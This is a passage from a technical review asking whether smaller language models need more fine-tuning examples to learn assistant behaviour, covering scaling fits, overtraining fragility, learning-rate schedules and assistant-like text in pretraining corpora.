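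| Base model | No tuning | Tuned on ChatGPT conversations | Tuned on 6,000 similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The choice of examples changed the 7B model's score by 12 points, while nearly doubling the parameters added 3 to 5. The 13B model also gained slightly more than the 7B model from the 6,000 targeted questions, so the gap between them did not narrow.

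### Llama-2 at 7B and 13B

Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest small-data comparison in *Instruct-SkillMix*. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to list the skills an assistant needs, then to write requests and answers that each combined two skills picked at random. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and 13B on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of these examples. The main measure was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a strong reference model. The win rates below are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10.

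| Measure | Model | 1,000 examples | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | 7B | 13.81 | 15.76 | 13.94 |
| | 13B | 22.69 | 22.75 | 23.05 |
| MT-Bench | 7B | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.31 |
| | 13B | 6.71 | 6.73 | 6.29 |
| GSM8K mathematics (%) | 7B | 14.78 | 15.92 | 14.63 |
| | 13B | 27.45 | 29.19 | 30.86 |

In every row, the 13B model did better with 1,000 examples than the 7B model did with any amount. Neither model improved steadily on the two chat measures as examples were added. The 7B model's bump at 2,000 examples is probably noise, because when Kaur and colleagues tuned another 7B model on four separate sets of 1,000 examples, its win rate varied by 1.7 points. Both Llama-2 models had the same batch size and learning rate, so this experiment avoids the confusion over batch sizes in LIMA's footnote about its 7B model.

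The 13B model needs at most 1,000 examples to score 20% on AlpacaEval. The 7B model needs more than 4,000, and its curve is so flat that it may never reach that score. However, one or two thousand examples were about enough for each model to reach its own best score. The result is therefore strong evidence that the larger model performs better, but no evidence that the smaller one learns the assistant's job more slowly.

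Kaur and colleagues attribute the plateau to the success of their data, saying that by 4,000 examples the tuned models were winning nearly half of their comparisons with GPT-4 on held-out requests and had begun to overfit. That may be true of the stronger base models in the study, but it seems unlikely for a 7B model stuck near 14% on AlpacaEval, which was probably limited by its base model. Llama-3 8B, a model of about the same size, climbed from 28% to 43% on the same three sets. The extra examples helped one small model but not the other, so size can't explain the difference.

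After tuning on 1,000 examples, the 7B model scored higher than its base model on all six standard benchmarks the team ran, so this tuning also avoided the damage seen with FLAN. Some of the gains were tiny, however.

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) cover a wider range of dataset sizes, from 1,000 examples to 52,000. They started with the 52,000 Alpaca examples that had served as a comparison for LIMA and simply kept the 1,000 with the longest responses. In a further version, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticise and rewrite those responses. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, without the correction for length.

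| Base model | All 52,000 | Longest 1,000 | LIMA's 1,000 | Longest 1,000, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.74 | 3.16 | 2.74 | 6.00 |
| Llama-2 13B | 3.90 | 4.80 | 5.64 | 8.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.42 | 7.13 | 6.76 | 11.74 |

The 7B model did slightly better when tuned on only the longest 1,000 examples than on all 52,000, which is evidence against the popular rule that small models need far more data. On MT-Bench, only the 13B base model scored higher with the full set (5.40 against 5.32). This is the reverse of the rule, but the gap is too small to draw a conclusion from. The comparison does not hold quality fixed, because the discarded examples were shorter and presumably worse, but it still shows that 1,000 examples can be enough at 7B as well as at 65B.

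Rewriting the same 1,000 examples nearly doubled the 7B model's win rate, raising it above the 13B model's win rate with the original versions. Mistral-7B also beat Llama-2 13B in all three of those columns when both were tuned on the same 1,000 examples, so a better base model mattered more than nearly twice as many parameters.

### Power laws from 7B to 70B

Raghavendra and colleagues disagree with the idea that a thousand examples are enough, and they tested a much wider range of sizes. They tuned Llama-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B and Llama-3 at 8B and 70B, along with Mistral-7B, on growing sets of examples for one task at a time. They scored the results with benchmarks instead of preference judges. The scores followed a power law,

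$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. A larger $a$ lifts the whole curve. A larger exponent $1/b$ means a larger proportional gain each time the data doubles: with an exponent of 0.15, doubling the examples raises the score by about 11%. Each cell below gives $a$, then the exponent.

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-step questions | Instruction following |
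|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 4.9, 0.164 | 8.4, 0.107 | 16.9, 0.105 |
| Llama-2 13B | 10.6, 0.137 | 9.8, 0.147 | 23.7, 0.095 |
| Llama-2 70B | 22.4, 0.145 | 23.1, 0.104 | 27.2, 0.115 |
| Llama-3 8B | 18.2, 0.137 | 10.8, 0.145 | 33.4, 0.074 |
| Llama-3 70B | 32.1, 0.110 | 23.6, 0.119 | 37.9, 0.085 |

Within each family, $a$ rises with model size on every task, but the exponent has no consistent relation to size. The smallest model has a slightly higher exponent than the 70B model on mathematics and multi-step questions, and a lower one on instruction following.

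Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that larger models learn better from additional data. Going from 100 mathematics examples to 5,000, the fitted curves rise from about 10 to 20 for Llama-2 7B and from about 44 to 77 for Llama-2 70B. The 70B model gains more points, but the 7B model gains slightly more in proportion to its starting score. Both comparisons are weak evidence because the fitted exponents are rough. The paper reports two separate fits for Llama-2 7B on mathematics, with exponents of 0.183 and 0.164, and that gap is as large as the one between the 7B and 70B models.

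The large differences in $a$ do imply a lower data requirement for the larger model whenever both have to reach the same score. The fitted constants make it possible to work out how many examples the smallest model in each family would need to match the 70B model after 100:

| Family | Task | 70B score after 100 examples | Examples the smallest model needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Mathematics | 44 | about 600,000 |
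| Llama-2 | Instruction following | 46 | about 15,000 |
| Llama-3 | Mathematics | 53 | about 2,500 |
| Llama-3 | Instruction following | 56 | about 1,100 |

The two Llama-2 figures far exceed the data the team had (7,500 mathematics problems and 5,000 instruction examples), so 600,000 is best read as "out of reach". The Llama-3 figures fall within the tested range and are more believable. They are also the best evidence in these studies that small models need far more examples, with a model about a ninth of the size needing 11 to 25 times as many.

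The size ratio is nearly the same in both families, but the smaller model's disadvantage on mathematics is hundreds of times greater for Llama-2. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine how many extra examples a smaller model needs to match a larger one. Differences in pretraining are the obvious candidate explanation.

The exact numbers are uncertain. Like the simple power law for loss, the formula fails at zero examples, where it gives a score of zero. The team also used larger batches for the 70B models, so with 100 examples a 70B model received about 19 updates over three epochs, while the small models received 150. The larger models' head start may therefore be even bigger than the fits suggest.

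Formatting errors, by contrast, had mostly disappeared after 100 examples in both Llama-3 8B and 70B. Since 100 was the smallest training set, the 70B model might have needed only ten. Still, if 100 is enough for the smaller model, it matters little in practice whether the larger one needs fewer examples.

### Size sweeps from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments mostly use Alibaba's Qwen models, which come in many sizes. One of them gives the popular rule some support. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, developed a way to select varied and informative examples from a pool of about 2 million, then tuned three base models on the selections. These are the AlpacaEval 2.0 scores:

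| Examples | Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 6.57 | 11.68 |
| 20,000 | 3.08 | 7.75 | 13.38 |
| 50,000 | 4.35 | 8.02 | 13.77 |

Between 20,000 and 50,000 examples, the two larger models had nearly stopped improving, while the 1.5B model gained 41%. This is what we would expect if the smallest model needed more data to approach its best score. However, its gain amounts to only about ten of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and the 3B model belongs to a newer generation than the other two. All three curves also start at ten times the size of LIMA's training set. The difference in scores is much clearer, with the 1.5B model still well below the 3B model even when trained on five times the data.

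In *DS$^2$-Instruct* (2026), which generates instruction data for specialised subjects, tuning improved Qwen models less as they grew from 3B to 14B, as measured on mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The larger models may have had less left to learn from the examples, and so would need fewer of them, or they may have started closer to the maximum score. Tuning each size on a series of smaller sets would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper varies the amount of data only for Mistral-7B, which kept improving from 1,000 examples to 6,000.

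*Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025) found no such shrinkage. Tuning on the same tool-use examples gave Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B a roughly constant advantage over their untuned versions, while scores rose with size throughout, so the difference was again one of level. This is weak evidence about alignment, because the starting models were already instruction-tuned and so had learned to behave as assistants.

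A small model's learning curve can also flatten early on a narrow task. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), Qwen-3-8B learned to identify where texts agree, differ or contradict each other. It got most of its improvement from the first 10% of the training data, and with 25% it was competitive with a 35B model. The paper varied the amount of training data only for the 8B model, so it's unclear whether a larger model would have levelled off even sooner.

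### How the measure changes the answer

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what they measured. Preference judges reward style, while benchmarks of mathematics or factual knowledge test skills that depend heavily on the base model.

Gudibande and colleagues measured style and factual accuracy separately. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone before tuning. After tuning on 20 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, the figure rose to 99% and stayed there. Crowd workers liked the tuned models' answers, even though the same kind of training had lowered accuracy on factual questions. In one example, the tuned model explained a machine-learning method in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

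Some parts of style take longer to learn. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the tuned model also used one 50% of the time after training on 20 million tokens, and 81% after 150 million. A second answer from ChatGPT itself matched 83% of the time. Twenty million tokens is, roughly, more than 10,000 examples. A base model can quickly adopt the general manner of an assistant but still need a lot of data to copy a particular assistant's habits. Most users would not care about the difference, but a study that counted those habits as style would report that style takes much more data to learn.

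A model tuned on long responses might win only because the judge prefers length, so Zhao and colleagues forced the competing models to write longer answers. GPT-4 still preferred the model tuned on the 1,000 longest examples. People preferred it too, in 71% of 425 comparisons with the model tuned on all 52,000. Tuning on LIMA's examples also raised Llama-2 7B's average on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests from 53.1% to 55.9%. So preference scores are somewhat informative. But the team left GSM8K, a math test, out of that average because every model did so badly on it, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that model size and extra examples both matter most in mathematics.

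More tuning data can appear to help or hurt the same model, depending on the measure. When Kaur and colleagues increased the tuning set from 1,000 to 4,000 examples, Llama-2 13B improved on GSM8K and stayed level on the length-corrected AlpacaEval. It got worse on the uncorrected version (from 22.5% to 20.7%), on MT-Bench, and on WildBench, a harder set of real user requests.

### Whether small models need far more examples

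These studies give little reason to think that smaller models need more examples to learn the basic manner of an assistant. Llama-2 7B scored about as well on preference measures after tuning on a thousand examples as it did after several thousand, and a well-chosen thousand worked at least as well as 52,000. LIMA also found that adding examples made little difference at 7B. Much smaller models may need more, as the 1.5B result from Wu and colleagues hints.

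A smaller model often needs more tuning examples to reach a given level of skill, sometimes vastly more. Where the difference is largest, collecting more examples is a poor way to make up for size. A developer whose 7B model falls short of a 70B one in mathematics could collect examples for years, when a better base model of the same size might close much of the gap. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023) tuned a 7.1-billion-parameter model on 200,000 to 2 million Chinese instruction examples. Skills such as summarising kept improving, but mathematics and code were still poor at 1 million examples and hardly improved afterwards. The team suspected that the model was too small or the examples too flawed, and left the effect of model size for later work.

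None of these teams ran the experiment that would settle how model size affects few-example alignment, which is to tune a small and a very large base model on 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 general assistant examples and score both style and skill. Kaur and colleagues came closest, but their smallest set had 1,000 examples and their larger model was less than twice the size of the smaller. If a 70B model can become an assistant with 50 examples and a 7B model needs 500, most of these studies would have missed the difference because they only tested larger sets.

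## Length of pretraining as a second part of scale

Models in the same family usually differ in both parameter count and length of pretraining, so comparing a small one with a large one mixes two kinds of scale. Longer pretraining generally helps, but doubling it seems to reduce the number of fine-tuning examples needed by far less than doubling the parameters does. Very long pretraining may also make a small model easier to damage in fine-tuning, and a developer could mistake that damage for a need for more examples.

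### Tokens and parameters in the LLaMA family

Touvron and colleagues trained their two smaller LLaMA models on 1.0 trillion tokens and their two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, differed too.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 0.00030 |
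| 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 0.00030 |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 0.00015 |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 0.00015 |

The 65B model saw 40% more text than the 7B model in total, but only about a seventh as much per parameter. A common rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) is that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed training budget. Touvron and colleagues deliberately trained the small models on far more than that because small models cost less to run, and found that the 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

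LIMA's 7B and 65B models therefore differ in parameter count, pretraining length and learning rate. The comparison of LLaMA 7B and 13B by Gudibande and colleagues better isolates the effect of parameter count, because those two models share a token count and a learning rate.

### What extra pretraining is worth in examples

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, measured the effects of model size and pretraining length separately. They pretrained models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters on two languages at a time, then fine-tuned them to translate or summarise. Their results fit the law

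$$L(X, D_f) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D_f^{\beta}} + E$$

where $D_f$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $X$ is either the number of parameters or the number of pretraining tokens. The team fitted the two versions separately, so $A$ and $\alpha$ depend on which one $X$ stands for. Because the law multiplies the two terms, doubling $X$ has the same effect on loss as multiplying the examples by $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The last two columns below come from that calculation, and the exponents are for fine-tuning that updates every weight.

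| Task | $\alpha$, model size | $\alpha$, pretraining tokens | $\beta$, examples | Doubling size equals | Doubling tokens equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 11 times the examples | 2.6 times |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 5.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Summarisation | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 6.8 times | 2.4 times |

Model size mattered most on all three tasks. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining, so a developer who cares only about the tuned model's loss would do better to add parameters than tokens.

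If these exponents held for LLaMA, the 65B model's extra 0.4 trillion tokens would explain very little of its advantage. Having nearly ten times the parameters would divide the reducible loss (the part above $E$) by 1.7 to 3.3, while having 40% more tokens would divide it by 1.04 to 1.07.

Under this law, $\beta$ is the same at every model size, so doubling the number of examples removes the same fraction of the reducible loss from a small model as from a large one, about 10% for English–German. A larger model needs fewer examples to reach any fixed target, but it does not approach its own irreducible loss any faster.

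These numbers come from experiments with far more examples than few-example alignment uses. When Zhang and colleagues updated every weight, they used at least 100,000 examples. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, they used as few as 8,000. In the LoRA experiments, the exponent for the number of examples fell to between 0.025 and 0.081. Model size still mattered more than pretraining length, though their exponents were fairly close on summarisation (0.11 for size and 0.073 for pretraining length).

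There is also less evidence on pretraining length than on size. It covers only a 1B model and token counts that differ by a factor of about three. To save money, the team used checkpoints from a single run instead of training a separate model for each length, which they acknowledge is not ideal. They also warn that translation and summarisation may be unusual, and that large and diverse pretraining data could matter more for creative writing, which is closer to what an assistant does.

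### The gap that more pretraining does not close

Under Zhang and colleagues' law, enough pretraining can bring the loss down to $E$ with any number of examples. This is not possible under Barnett's law, because the transfer gap $G$ remains after any amount of pretraining.

Barnett's model came from Pythia, a family with public checkpoints. The constants fitted for five kinds of text make it possible to work out what the last doubling of pretraining, from about 150 billion to 300 billion tokens, was worth in fine-tuning data:

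| Fine-tuning text | Transfer gap $G$ | Last doubling of pretraining equals |
|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 8.5 times the fine-tuning data |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 1.8 times |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.4 times |
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 1.1 times |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 1.04 times |

The same extra pretraining saved many examples for one kind of text and almost none for another. The figure for mathematics is very rough because it depends on a small and uncertain exponent, but the contrast with the encyclopedia is too large to be an accident of the fit. The number of examples that longer pretraining saves therefore depends on the kind of text.

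The gap depends on more than how unfamiliar a text is. Pythia's corpus contained the Enron emails, yet the gap was larger on them than on mathematics papers written after the corpus was built. The gap was small on the genome, although it looks nothing like web text, and Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure for any model to learn.

Barnett did not fit the law to conversations with an assistant, so it is unknown whether the transfer gap for such conversations is small enough for a long-trained 7B model to learn them from few examples. The fine-tuning sets also had only 10 to 1,100 tokens, and the largest was about as long as two of LIMA's Stack Exchange answers. Barnett speculates that larger models have smaller gaps, but dropped model size from the study because of the cost.

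### When longer pretraining makes a model harder to tune

Both laws assume that extra pretraining never hurts. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case where it did, in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at points between 0.04 and 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. They tuned each one on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions and responses. They chose the learning rate that gave the best AlpacaEval score and averaged three runs.

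Before tuning, later checkpoints were better on every benchmark. After tuning, the checkpoint trained on about 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its overall performance matched that of the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the term seems too strong for a loss of two or three points. They saw a similar decline after tuning on 200,000 examples from TULU, another instruction dataset.

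Longer pretraining harmed OLMo-1B beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, but the harm did not appear in OLMo 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion. The larger models may just not have trained for long enough, since 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a 7B model. If the ratio of tokens to parameters is what matters, LLaMA 7B, at 149, was far below the level at which OLMo-1B was harmed.

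To find the cause, the team pretrained much smaller models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. Then they added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text. Noise of the same size did more damage the longer a model had trained. For small amounts of noise, a standard approximation gives the expected rise in loss as

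$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the noise and $\mathrm{Tr}\,H$ adds up how steeply the loss curves upward as each weight changes. Researchers call a model with high curvature sharp. With larger noise the real damage was well above this estimate, so curvature is only part of the explanation.

Springer and colleagues also studied a simplified linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the $n$th feature, $\gamma$ the size of the noise and $d$ the width of the network, then learning that feature changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

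$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Each new feature improves the network's predictions but also increases the damage that noise can do. Once the features still to be learned are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, this harm outweighs the benefit, and more pretraining makes the disturbed network worse.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect to random weight changes, even though it moves weights in a useful direction. At a fixed learning rate, it did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped only sometimes. In the main experiment, which used 30-million-parameter models, longer pretraining still eventually worsened web-text prediction after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks, and worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself for two.

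### Token count or learning rate

The OLMo-1B checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as token count, because developers usually lower the rate as pretraining goes on. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this decay, and not the number of tokens alone, makes later checkpoints fragile.

Rofin and colleagues' best evidence is SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. The loss of general ability in fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that the decay was the cause.

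Token count may still matter. In the small models that Springer and colleagues pretrained, sensitivity increased with the number of tokens even though the learning rate fell to zero in every run. But longer runs also take more steps at low learning rates, so this experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, changed the schedule while keeping the data and model size fixed. The table shows how models pretrained without any decay compared with the best result from any schedule that included it, in benchmark points:

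| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, on 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |

The models without decay were worse as base models but slightly better as assistants, even though the team searched a wide range of fine-tuning learning rates for every model. The gains were small but consistent across all three cases. They also support the link with sharpness, since decay left the 1B models two to three times as sharp. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that an optimiser designed to avoid sharp solutions delayed overtraining in models with 60 million parameters, and that a higher peak learning rate in pretraining also reduced forgetting.

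The choice of checkpoint therefore matters when comparing base models. Two models with the same size, corpus and token count can respond differently to the same examples if only one had finished its learning-rate decay. The model with the better benchmark score before tuning will not necessarily make the better assistant.

### How fragility can look like a need for more examples

Suppose a developer tunes a small, long-trained model and a large, briefly trained one on the same 1,000 examples with the same learning rate. The small model is more sensitive to weight changes, so the same updates destroy more of the ability it gained in pretraining. It scores badly, so the developer adds several thousand examples. These cover more subjects and restore some of the lost ability, which raises the score. The developer concludes that small models need more examples, but a lower learning rate might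 have prevented most of the damage.

Rofin and colleagues provide some support for the first half of this explanation. They tuned four 1B models at various learning rates and compared them at points of equal fit to the tuning data. The models tuned at lower rates kept more of their general ability. OLMo-1B's internal representations moved away from the base model's fastest in the first steps of tuning, and they moved further at higher rates. Tuning a later pretraining checkpoint had much the same effect as raising the learning rate.

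None of these studies tested the second half, that extra examples would repair the damage, or looked for overtraining with only 1,000 examples. Tuning on a small dataset can still change the model substantially, because the developer may pass over the data many times. LIMA's 15 passes came to about 470 updates, compared with about 700 for one pass through Anthropic-HH in the batches of 256 that Springer and colleagues used.

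Springer and colleagues found that a learning rate low enough to protect a model's old abilities can leave it worse at the new task. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest rate that does not hurt performance on the tuning task, but they compared models by how well the models fitted the training examples, not by how well they followed new instructions. A fair test of the popular rule would use the best learning rate for each combination of base model and number of examples. Kaur and colleagues, who ran the cleanest comparison at 7B and 13B, used one learning rate for both sizes.

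Fragility is unlikely to explain most of the difference between small and large models. Llama-3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, while Llama-2 7B was trained on about 2 trillion. If long pretraining were a serious handicap at this size, Llama-3 8B should have been harder to tune. Yet it scored twice as high as Llama-2 7B after tuning on 1,000 examples in experiments by Kaur and colleagues.

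## Assistant-like text in pretraining corpora

Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B, which gave different results after fine-tuning on the same 1,000 examples, also had different pretraining data. Text that resembles an assistant answering a request enters a corpus in four ways: as ordinary question-and-answer pages, as chatbot output on the web, as instruction data that developers add on purpose, and as synthetic text from aligned models. The last three have grown quickly since 2023. By late 2025, at least one well-documented base model had been trained on over a million assistant conversations before any stage its developer called fine-tuning. LIMA's 1,000 examples would increase that total by less than 0.1%.

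### Question-and-answer pages

LLaMA, the base model for LIMA, had already been trained on many questions and answers before Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it. Touvron and colleagues took 2% of its pretraining mixture from Stack Exchange, or about 28 billion tokens for the 65B model and 20 billion for the 7B. They removed the HTML and sorted the answers to each question from highest score to lowest, so a question was usually followed by its top-scoring answer. Zhou and colleagues used the same pairing for LIMA's 400 Stack Exchange examples. The 65B model's pretraining data included roughly 100,000 times as much Stack Exchange text as those examples contain.

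LLaMA had not necessarily seen the pages that LIMA used, despite the shared format. Touvron and colleagues kept only the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites, while Zhou and colleagues drew on 174 and sampled them more evenly than in proportion to their size. Many of LIMA's examples must have come from smaller sites outside LLaMA's Stack Exchange data, though LLaMA may have seen some of those pages in the general web crawls that made up most of its corpus.

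LIMA's 200 wikiHow articles may overlap with pretraining data in the same way. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, suggests that many wikiHow pages may be in web-crawled datasets and may appear more often in some models' training data than in others'. Nobody has counted the wikiHow pages in LLaMA's corpus.

Developers can also make web text more assistant-like by choosing which pages to keep. The main web source for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is DCLM-Baseline, a collection filtered by a small classifier that scores each page by its resemblance to a set of good examples. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) explain in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that these examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instruction data. DCLM-Baseline supplied 3.71 trillion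 of OLMo 2's 3.90 trillion pretraining tokens. The filter therefore selected nearly all of the model's pretraining text for its resemblance to answers to requests, even though people wrote most of that text before chatbots were common.

### Chatbot text on the web

After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, people began to publish its output. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the web AI-generated text now affects. They ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open pretraining corpora. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no such text.

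By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Projecting backward at the later rate gives a share of about 11% in January 2025.

These percentages do not measure the share of assistant-like text in a corpus. They count pages instead of tokens, and they count a page in full even if a person wrote it and a chatbot polished it. More importantly, few of these pages are likely to be chat transcripts. A roofer's website written by a chatbot can teach a base model the chatbot's phrasing and layout, but it contains no request followed by a reply.

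Studies of pretraining corpora show when assistant-like text began to increase, but not by how much. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a detector on two large corpora, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The estimated probability of AI-written text was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a 2024 account of how the company built an open web corpus, finds a similar pattern with a cruder method, counting seven phrases typical of ChatGPT, including "delve" and "as a large language model". The phrases stayed about equally common until a crawl from spring 2023 and then became much more frequent. "As a large language model" probably tracks pasted chatbot replies most closely, but people also write it when discussing chatbots, and the plot combines all seven phrases. No published measurement seems to isolate chatbot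 transcripts.

The share of AI text in a finished corpus could be higher or lower than its share on the web. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-connected sites but only 11.6% of pages from the most central ones, so a developer who favours well-known sites would collect less of it. A quality filter can also raise the share. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the successor to OLMo 2, the team trained its quality classifier on the same two kinds of good example as DCLM's, plus two sets of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. It then repeated the highest-scoring pages several times in the corpus. Pages that sound like a chatbot probably scored well, although the team does not report testing this.

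OLMo 2 is a useful exception. Its main web source, DCLM-Baseline, covers crawls only up to 2022, so it contains almost no ChatGPT output. But OLMo 2's developers added a great deal of assistant-like text to the training data.

### Instruction data that developers add on purpose

Several developers since LLaMA have mixed instruction data into pretraining, although researchers often assume that a base model was never trained on labelled requests and responses. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, define base models as those pretrained only on unlabelled text, and they do not expect chat-template markers to appear in pretraining data. That is a fair description of LLaMA, but not of the later models whose pretraining included instruction data.

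Alibaba's Qwen2 is the best-known case. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists "high-quality multi-task instruction data" among the model's pretraining text. Readers pointed this out while discussing *Base LLMs refuse too*, a blog post by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), and one argued that Qwen2's base models are therefore very different from traditional base models such as GPT-2. The report's phrase does not specify the amount or format of the data, so it is unclear whether the model was trained on thousands of examples or billions of tokens.

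The Allen Institute publishes both. It put its instruction data into mid-training, the late stage of pretraining on smaller and more selected data:

| Kind of text | OLMo 2 7B, of 50 billion tokens | Olmo 3, of 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN (language tasks rewritten as instructions) | 8.3 billion | 5.0 billion |
| Stack Exchange questions with answers | 1.2 billion | none listed |
| Tülu 3 (fine-tuning examples for assistants) | none | 1.1 billion |
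| Synthetic questions and answers | none | 13.9 billion |
| Thinking traces (a model's written reasoning) | none | 8.3 billion |
| Mathematics, mostly synthetic | 10.4 billion | 19.2 billion |

The recipe for the data in the Stack Exchange row is very close to LIMA's. Walsh and colleagues kept only questions with an accepted answer, at least 3 votes for the question and at least 5 for the answer. That left 2.48 million question-and-answer pairs, and the 7B model was trained on all of them. LIMA used 400 pairs from the same site, selected with a stricter filter.

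The data in the Tülu 3 row is even closer to ordinary supervised fine-tuning data, because the Allen Institute assembled it to fine-tune assistants. Olmo 3's mid-training included 1.45 million documents from this dataset. They average about 760 tokens each, almost the same as LIMA's examples, so the "base" model had already been trained on the equivalent of 1,450 LIMA training sets.

FLAN is a weaker substitute for chat data because its answers are very short. It supplies far more tokens, but a model that learned from it alone might answer a request for advice very curtly. A total for "instruction data" can therefore mislead readers unless the developer also describes the responses.

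The Olmo 3 team left out the chat template and separated the turns with blank lines. In short training runs with the usual special markers, the resulting models kept printing those markers in their answers. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test fell from 49% to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answer. With a template written in ordinary text, accuracy was 46%. Chan and colleagues are therefore right about the markers in Olmo 3's case, but the data still contained requests and responses. The remaining differences between this stage and fine-tuning are mostly that ordinary text surrounds the examples and that the loss in pretraining normally covers the request as well as the response.

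One of the team's stated aims was to prepare the model for fine-tuning. While developing the mid-training mixture, the team fine-tuned models trained on candidate versions and compared the results, so the final mixture was chosen partly for how well the base model responds to later examples.

### Text written or rewritten by aligned models

Synthetic text became attractive because strict filters leave too little web text for very long training runs. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Nemotron-CC* that some popular filtered corpora discard 90% of their data, which is a problem for a developer who wants 15 trillion tokens. Part of their solution is to have language models rephrase web pages. Some of the resulting text is questions and answers based on those pages. The mid-training inventory in *Olmo 3* lists 487 billion tokens of this question-and-answer text, about 17 times as much as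 all the Stack Exchange text LLaMA 65B was trained on.

Olmo 3 used only 5 billion of those tokens. In short trial runs, the question-and-answer part improved the model, while Nemotron-CC's other rewritten formats, such as summaries of knowledge, did worse than natural web text. The team also had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit posts and comments into 21.6 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, and had Qwen2.5 32B Instruct write 4.2 billion tokens of questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. The mid-training mixture used 5.9 billion tokens of the Reddit set and 3 billion of the Wikipedia set.

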